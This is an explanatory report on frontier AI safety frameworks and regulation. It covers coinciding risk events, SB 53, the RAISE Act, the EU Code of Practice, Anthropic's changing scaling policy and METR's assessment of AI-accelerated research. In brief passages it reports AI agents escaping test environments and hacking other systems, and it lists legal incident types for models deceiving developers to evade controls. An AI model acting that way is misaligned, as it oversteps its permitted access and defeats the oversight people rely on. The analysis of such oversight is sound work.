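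The same structure fits AI developers reasonably well. Suppose each quarter has an 8 percent chance of bringing some common cause, such as a major research advance, that raises the chance of each event to 70 percent. If each event's overall rate stays at 10 percent, quarters with the common cause account for 0.08 × 0.7 = 5.6 percentage points of that rate. The other 4.4 points must come from the 92 percent of quarters without it, so each event's chance in those quarters is 0.044 ÷ 0.92, or about 4.8 percent.

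In a quarter with the common cause, the chance of two or more events is 1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup> − (4 × 0.7 × 0.3<sup>3</sup>), or 91.6 percent. In an ordinary quarter, each event has a 4.8 percent chance instead of 70 percent, and the same formula gives 1.3 percent. Weighting these results by the chance of each kind of quarter gives (0.08 × 91.6) + (0.92 × 1.3), or about 8.5 percent. The chance of all four events is about 0.08 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 1.9 percent, almost all of it from quarters with the common cause.

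| Events in a quarter | Independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 75.7% |
| One | 29.2% | 15.8% |
| Two | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Three | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Four | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Two or more | 5.2% | 8.5% |

The chance of a joint event rises by a little over half, while the chance of all four together rises nearly 200-fold. A developer that tracked each event separately would see no difference, since each still happens in one quarter out of ten. It would have more quarters with no events, and only about half as many with a single event to practise on. If something did go wrong, the chance that it was part of a joint event would be 35 percent instead of 15 percent.

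The common cause also makes combinations of three or more events matter more. Pairs make up only 38 percent of joint events, compared with 93 percent if the events were independent, so rules for the six pairs would leave most joint events uncovered. A developer therefore can't rely on the pattern seen in software, where NIST, the American standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer involve three or more.

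Slow responses raise the risk further. If every response takes nine months, the responses to any two events in the same nine months overlap. At 10 percent a quarter, each event has a 27 percent chance of happening in that time, and the chance of two or more happening is about 30 percent even if the events are independent.

Real events won't all have the same probability, and some could make others less likely, as when a strict new law slows a developer's rivals. Still, there is reason to expect some common cause. Painter argues that if AI begins to automate AI research, it becomes hard to set an upper limit on what models can do, and so hard to rule out any of the other dangerous capabilities. The advance that crossed one threshold would then make it uncertain whether models had crossed the others too.

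### Why nobody writes a rule for every state

A lawyer could draft a clause for each of the 16 states, but the list treats "a rival's move" as a single yes-or-no event, when it could be anything from a rumour to a public release. Adding a fifth yes-or-no event would also double the number of states to 32.

Economists call a contract complete if it covers everything that could ever happen. Oliver Hart (2017) writes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that real contracts "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hart a share of the 2016 economics prize, it wrote in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) that no contract can specify every eventuality.

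*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why contracts are incomplete. People can't think of every circumstance, and thinking and drafting cost money. Some conditions are no use in a contract because whoever enforces it couldn't verify them. The parties may also leave matters open on purpose, because they expect to know more later or because they benefit from ambiguity. All of these reasons apply to safety frameworks too. For example, outsiders can't verify how well a rival protects its model, and Mengesha suggests that companies resist precise triggers because flexibility may be valuable under competitive pressure.

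Ordinary contracts can work despite their gaps because other institutions fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't mention hurricanes, but if one destroys the crop, custom and law can supply the missing term. A voluntary safety framework has much less of this support, and there are few precedents for what a careful developer does when a theft and a capability jump coincide.

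For Hart, the important question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it left out. In one of his examples, a power plant built next to a coal mine has a long-term contract for pure coal that doesn't define purity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The mine's owner decides what kind of coal to dig, so the owner can supply ashy coal and charge heavily for anything better.

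In a safety framework, the developer usually holds that right. Its leaders decide what to do in the eleven joint states unless a provision gives the decision to someone else. The comparison with a contract is imperfect, because a framework is mostly a one-sided promise that the public cannot renegotiate. But Hart's work shows that a document can specify who chooses an action without specifying the action. He cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital deals, in which investors often gain control of the board if the firm's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Anthropic's requirement that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve certain marginal-risk decisions is a mild version of this, because the two bodies gain a veto while management still proposes what to do.

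### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Contract theory explains why gaps exist, but not why a small one could lead to a catastrophe. The usual starting point for that question is the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Because the system is complex, two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected. They then cascade because the system is tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next.

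A developer could have an accident of this kind without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose its security team finds signs of an intruder and takes a group of servers offline to investigate. The capability tests run on those servers, so the next round is delayed by five weeks. Meanwhile, engineers keep training the model and colleagues use it for their work. It crosses a capability threshold in the second week, and for three weeks the company has a dangerous model with ordinary protections. Taking the servers offline was sensible, and so was postponing tests that couldn't run.

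Perrow recommends building systems from modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread. Here, either spare test servers or a rule that training stops when tests lapse would have been enough.

Perrow doesn't consider every disaster normal in this sense. He excludes Fukushima because the plant's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By that standard, a company that knows its two emergency plans need the same six people, and doesn't fix the conflict, can't blame complexity when both plans fail.

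Other researchers doubted that such accidents were inevitable. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied organisations that run hazardous technology while avoiding accidents. One habit Dietterich draws from that work is constantly checking whether a system's known inputs explain its behaviour or something else is going on. In the server example, an engineer with that habit might have asked what else depended on those machines. So tight coupling makes joint failures more likely, but good organisation can partly compensate.

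### Would one strict rule be enough?

A sceptic could reply that a developer doesn't need sixteen rules, let alone 65, because it can simply refuse to deploy a model until the safeguards are in place. This default applies regardless of how many events have happened or in what order.

Versions of the rule already exist, including the fallback in Karnofsky's example. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) builds it into a more formal scheme. A developer first sets the level of risk it will tolerate, then pairs each measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, with a measurable standard that its controls must meet. If the controls fall short, the developer pauses development until they meet the standard.

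The default of not releasing a model deals with much of what can go wrong. It applies in states that nobody described, and it settles the conflict between delaying and relaxing as long as no competitor clause can override it. When reviewers are busy, an unreleased model waits in the queue, which is inconvenient but safe. A model that has overshot two thresholds stays unreleased, just like a model that has passed one. The default also works when evidence is damaged, if the burden of proof is on the developer and safeguards it can't verify therefore count as missing.

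Some evidence from engineering also suggests that simple rules can do nearly as well as complicated ones. Lagos and Ávila compared repair policies on 22 networks with up to 30 components. One policy was to repair whenever the system's expected remaining life fell below a single threshold. It typically cost only 0.36 percent more than the best possible policy, which chose separately for every state. But unlike AI developers, the operators in this study could see exactly which parts had failed and could always carry out the repair.

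When the default fails, it is usually because the danger no longer depends on what the developer deploys. If someone steals the weights, for instance, the developer needs to do things the default doesn't mention, such as warning likely targets and helping to trace the thieves.

The case for waiting is more disputed when a rival has already released a comparable model with poor safeguards. A developer that waits avoids adding to the danger and may keep some pressure on others to wait too. But waiting doesn't remove the rival's model, and it could delay defensive tools that would help people cope with it. METR's competitor clause makes an exception for this situation, but Painter thinks it quite likely that companies will feel pressure to break their own red lines because someone else has. Allowing the exception means the default can't be completely strict, though omitting it may sometimes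 do more harm than good.

Ten of the eleven joint states include a security breach, a rival's move or both. The exception is a capability jump together with a change in law or government pressure. The default will often be adequate in the other ten, because many breaches don't result in stolen weights and many rival releases are harmless. But it can't guarantee that the developer controls the remaining danger.

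Overstretched staff are a problem mainly for models that are already in use. Holding back a new model takes no reviewers, but staff have to discover that a released model's safeguards have stopped working, then withdraw it without cutting off customers who depend on it for urgent work. If those staff are busy with a breach, the model stays on sale because nobody has established that it should be withdrawn. A default about deployment also doesn't cover the company's own use of the model, which was the source of the danger in the server example.

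## What does the law require when events coincide?

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier developers, but none has a rule for events that coincide. Their laws set separate duties for dangerous models, serious incidents and policy changes, and a developer must carry out every duty that applies. The laws also change what a developer risks by breaking its own safety framework. In 2024 it mainly risked criticism, but it now risks a fine in California and will in New York from 1 January 2027.

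### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other topics, capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and the company's own use of its models.

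SB 53 lets each company decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough, but the company must then follow the framework it sets. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks that framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

A company may still weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, a term SB 53 doesn't define, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

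Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
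- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The condition attached to theft is a serious weakness. If thieves copied a model capable of advising on biological weapons, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until the theft led to someone being hurt.

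New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same condition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version follows SB 53 closely, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

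New York's RAISE Act also requires more explanation than SB 53. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. Penalties under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

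A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements. It is still small. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

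### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

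Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to the Maltese data protection regulator's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

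The Code comes closer than the American laws to addressing events that coincide. A company that signs it must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate. Those grounds include a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards becoming less effective, and serious incidents or near misses involving the company's own models or similar ones. One reassessment could therefore cover a capability jump, a breach and an accident at a rival. The reviewers must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The Code doesn't rank the tasks that result, so the company must still decide what to do first.

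Companies must also write scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm. Because the requirement applies to one risk at a time, a company could write one scenario about biological weapons and another about hacking without considering what happens if hackers steal a weapons-capable model. The company may combine the two, and a good risk team probably would.

The Code's deadlines for an initial incident report depend on the harm:

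| Type of incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Unlike the American laws, the Code requires companies to report a serious theft even if nobody has been hurt.

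### One week in January

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code sells a model in California, New York and the EU. On Monday 11 January 2027, new tests show that the model can advise novices on biological weapons. The model lacks adequate safeguards, so the company's framework requires the company to withdraw it within 48 hours.

On Wednesday the company learns that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Its staff work on the breach, and the model stays on sale. On Friday, with nobody hurt so far, the company amends its framework to allow 30 days for a withdrawal instead of 48 hours.

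| Event | California | New York | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: threshold crossed | No immediate notice; any assessment of the risk from internal use goes in a regular summary, normally every three months | The same | No fixed date; the company must reassess the risk and may have to update its report on the model |
| Wednesday: weights stolen | No incident report | No incident report | Initial report by Monday 18 January |
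| Friday: framework amended | Publish the new version and a justification by 14 February | The same | Give access to the unredacted version, with a changelog explaining the change, by Friday 22 January |

The amendment clearly needs justifying, since it lengthens a safety deadline fifteenfold. It probably doesn't excuse the company for missing its 48-hour deadline on Wednesday, two days before the rule changed, so either attorney general could argue that the company had broken its framework.

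Neither state law specifies which version the company must comply with after Friday, while the new version is still unpublished. The company has up to 30 days to publish it, and until then the public can see only the old one. Publishing the amendment before relying on it would be safer.

Suppose that on Wednesday the company also learns that someone has used the stolen copy to injure a person, and that further attacks are imminent. It must alert an appropriate authority by Thursday, report to New York by Saturday 16 January and report to California by 28 January. The European deadline for the breach is still 18 January, and none of these deadlines extends another. Calling the police doesn't replace the report to New York, as Wiley points out, and laws on data breaches or securities may require further notices.

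If nobody is hurt, only the AI Office is certain to receive both an account of the theft and the reason for the amendment. The states will see the company's published justification, but the company may redact details to protect its cybersecurity as long as it describes the kind of information it removed and why. Readers could then find it hard to tell whether the amendment was a sensible emergency measure or an excuse.

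In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help if one state had received a report that another needed, but not if the developer didn't have to report a theft to any state.

### When the law itself changes

The deadlines in this example assume that the law stays the same until mid-February, but it may change. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress suspended state AI laws on 1 February, the company might no longer have to publish its justification in California, though it would still have its European duties. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a new federal contract could change a company's obligations without any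 new legislation.

Federal attempts to override state law began before the RAISE Act was final. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 called for measures, including possible lawsuits, against "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The order also threatened states' federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. A lawsuit could leave a developer unsure for months whether a state duty would survive.

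In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The 269-page draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft shows that a law overriding state rules could still increase oversight, by replacing a developer's state duties with more demanding federal ones.

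Regulators can also act under existing laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices without an AI-specific statute. If a company misled customers about its safeguards, the agency might have a case even if Congress had overridden every state AI law.

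The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority.

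The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. One side can argue that an experiment is still research when something goes wrong. The other can reply that an agent attacking a real company's computers is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The Code's signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's powers beyond the Act. Those powers over accidents inside AI companies therefore depend heavily on the scope of the exemption.

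These inquiries are an example of a chain, because the incidents at the companies prompted them. Developers should therefore expect new legal demands to arrive while they are still responding to a breach or an accident.

The November 2026 elections make further change more likely because Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Hearings and subpoenas are easier to predict than a statute, since the new majority can start them without the president's signature. Spangler reports that New York's governor has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch".

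### Does law make the commitments steadier?

A good argument for the law is that it makes it harder for companies to retreat quietly. In the January example, the company can't simply ignore its 48-hour rule or delete it from its website. It has to explain the change publicly, and a false explanation could be a separate violation. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

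The American fines are too small to be much of a deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Delaying an important model could easily cost more. Publicity, lawsuits and the risk of provoking stricter laws are probably stronger deterrents. European fines are large enough to deter companies by themselves.

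But law can also discourage specific promises, because vague ones are harder to break. A developer that promises to withdraw a model within 48 hours can miss the deadline, but a promise to "respond appropriately" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 requires a framework but doesn't set a standard for how definite its commitments must be, so either promise could satisfy it. New York's requirement for detail should help, depending on how strictly the new office applies it.

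OpenAI's choice of documents shows how this could work. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document on 28 May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But only the Preparedness Framework explicitly promises to halt development at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework does prohibit deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which leaves much more room for judgement.

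This doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding liability. The two documents define catastrophic risk differently, and a company may reasonably want to experiment with stricter rules without being fined for each mistake. The legal document also has no competitor clause, so it doesn't explicitly permit OpenAI to relax because a rival is careless. Still, the halt would be easier for California to enforce if OpenAI had put it in the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

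Reporting duties could also take staff away from the emergency. Lawyers can write the notices, but they need the engineers investigating a breach to tell them what the intruder took, and the people testing the model to tell them what a thief could do with it. If someone were hurt in the January example, those specialists would have to help with reports to the police, New York and the AI Office within five days.

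The laws limit this burden somewhat. California requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and both states let companies amend their reports later. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less inclined to spend days having lawyers check every word, although the law firm act legal is not sure this principle will hold in practice. Samwald and colleagues also want companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about the causes of an incident is often scattered or overwritten before anyone looks for it. A company with good records could send its first reports quickly and keep most of its engineers working on the breach.

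## How did Anthropic's commitments change as capability, rivals and government moved?

Anthropic followed its if-then commitment in May 2025, when it had to decide whether a new model might have crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its most serious threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The rewritten policy called for more security research, monitoring and reporting at that point, but no automatic pause.

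### May 2025: a threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, was a set of safeguards mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model needed them.

Under the policy, the answer was clear because the burden of proof was on Anthropic. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since October 2024 the company had needed to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and it had to act if it couldn't.

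As Karnofsky had warned, passing the quick biology tests didn't settle how dangerous a model was. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that it could put all the safeguards in place without help from other companies.

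The company had narrowed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The company argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to get past those safeguards with a universal jailbreak than by stealing the model. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

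This reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because a single employee could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. The change made the standard easier to meet, though the dates don't show that this was Anthropic's reason for making it.

Still, the response was definite and feasible, and it probably reduced the risk of misuse. The case was relatively easy, since the company could add the safeguards at a reasonable cost and release the model anyway.

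### February 2026: the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The company had called its earlier policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

That promise had always allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed a broader exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to regulate.

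Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but made strong security against theft by states a recommendation to the whole industry. It also removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

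In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself.

Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems for the change. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since RAND had described the highest security level it defined as "currently not possible".

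Any one of these problems might have been manageable. Together, they meant that Anthropic could reach a dangerous threshold, fail to convince anyone else of the danger, lack the security it had promised, and have no government to make its rivals wait. The problems developed together, though gradually, and part of this scenario was still a forecast. The company wrote that a situation where one developer paused while careless rivals continued had "not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

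Anthropic was also in open conflict with the US Defense Department that week. On 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

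The timing doesn't show that the dispute caused the rewrite. Anthropic's published reasons include an "anti-regulatory political climate" but not the Defense Department, and the disputed restrictions concerned how customers could use its models, not when it would pause. Still, the overlap meant the same people had to handle two demanding problems at once, since under the policy the chief executive helps propose changes and the board approves them.

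### Can a promise to pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 has three steps:

- The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does.
- If one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
- An unconditional promise to pause can therefore increase the total risk.

A single developer's share of the risk can be important even though the total depends on every developer. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of two careless rivals has a 2 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 4.9 percent. If the careful company pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls to about 4.0 percent.

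In this example, the pause would backfire only if it raised each rival's risk from 2 percent to more than about 2.5 percent. That could happen if the careful company lost its influence over regulation or stopped producing safety research that others use. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the real effect in its policy.

The claim that the least careful developers set the pace also depends on how far behind they are. A company loses little by pausing briefly if its rivals are far behind, and Anthropic accepts this by keeping a duty to delay when it has a clear lead. A company loses much more by pausing in a close race, especially when progress is fast. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month pause gives up as much ground as a six-month pause once did.

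Rivals and governments might also respond to a pause by Anthropic. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that the risks were serious, and could have spurred others to solve the collective problem. Anthropic's argument is weaker if a pause might change how rivals and governments behave, because their behaviour is what makes pausing alone so unattractive.

The conclusion is still correct in a limited sense, because an unconditional promise could increase the risk in some circumstances. But that only supports having an exception, which the old policy already had. It doesn't show that a company should start from weaker safeguards and strengthen them only when rivals do.

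Williams and Freund offer a better defence of the change. They argue that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Using the exception would also have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Version 3.0 deals with the first problem by letting the company admit to a danger without having to stop. The second remains, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small.

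### The dispute over the broken promise

Some critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on. They report that employees had described the policy as binding, and that some people had made career decisions on that basis. They also object that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. He adds that he always presented if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and that he had discussed escape clauses. That is a fair description of his Carnegie paper, but it doesn't address the complaint about what other employees told people. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct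 that impression. They were less worried than some others about losing the promise, because they had thought a pause unlikely anyway.

Another criticism is that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could use its change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency. Williams and Freund also doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract as much attention as a pause.

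Karnofsky thinks that support for slowing AI down fell well short of what he had hoped, and that demanding too much can do harm. Critics reply that frontier developers help create that support, and that Anthropic should be much more vocal about the incentives that made it retreat. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics, arguing that if the problem needs collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

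The new policy also leaves more to Anthropic's discretion. The company sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, neither of which would depend on what rivals do.

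Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, citing the sensitivity of some information, it stopped promising to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

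Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the quality of Anthropic's disclosures much more important.

### How the automated-research threshold moved

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times as its models approached it.

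| Version | When a model, or AI progress, crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI |
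| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) broadened the threshold in two ways. A change in the overall pace of research could now trigger it, as well as what a single model could do. The new wording also included progress that the company expects, which let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete.

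The July revision, version 3.4, made the threshold for AI-accelerated progress harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic's models would now improve by 5 points a year without AI's help, have never sustained more than 8 points a year without it, and are actually improving by 10. Under version 3.1, this would be fast enough, because 10 is double 5. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 16 points a year, double the earlier record. The threshold is also now met only if the company considers further acceleration likely, whereas under version 3.1 it only had to be possible.

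The stricter wording makes sense because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes might never lead to that. But the revision also shows that the choice of baseline can matter a lot, since the same facts could have crossed the threshold in April and missed it by a wide margin in July.

### What METR found

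METR questioned Anthropic's evidence well before November. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations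 leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR published this review on 5 November with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

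The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
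| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but was very unsure. It is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic had reached double the earlier rate, because the confidence interval extends well above and below two. METR's comparison period may also differ from the policy's baseline, which has to exclude significant help from AI.

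Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This fits the company's worry about a race, but it means competition weakened the public evidence for a capability trigger.

The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

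Cotra also worked out how much faster algorithms would have to improve for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes half, and growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

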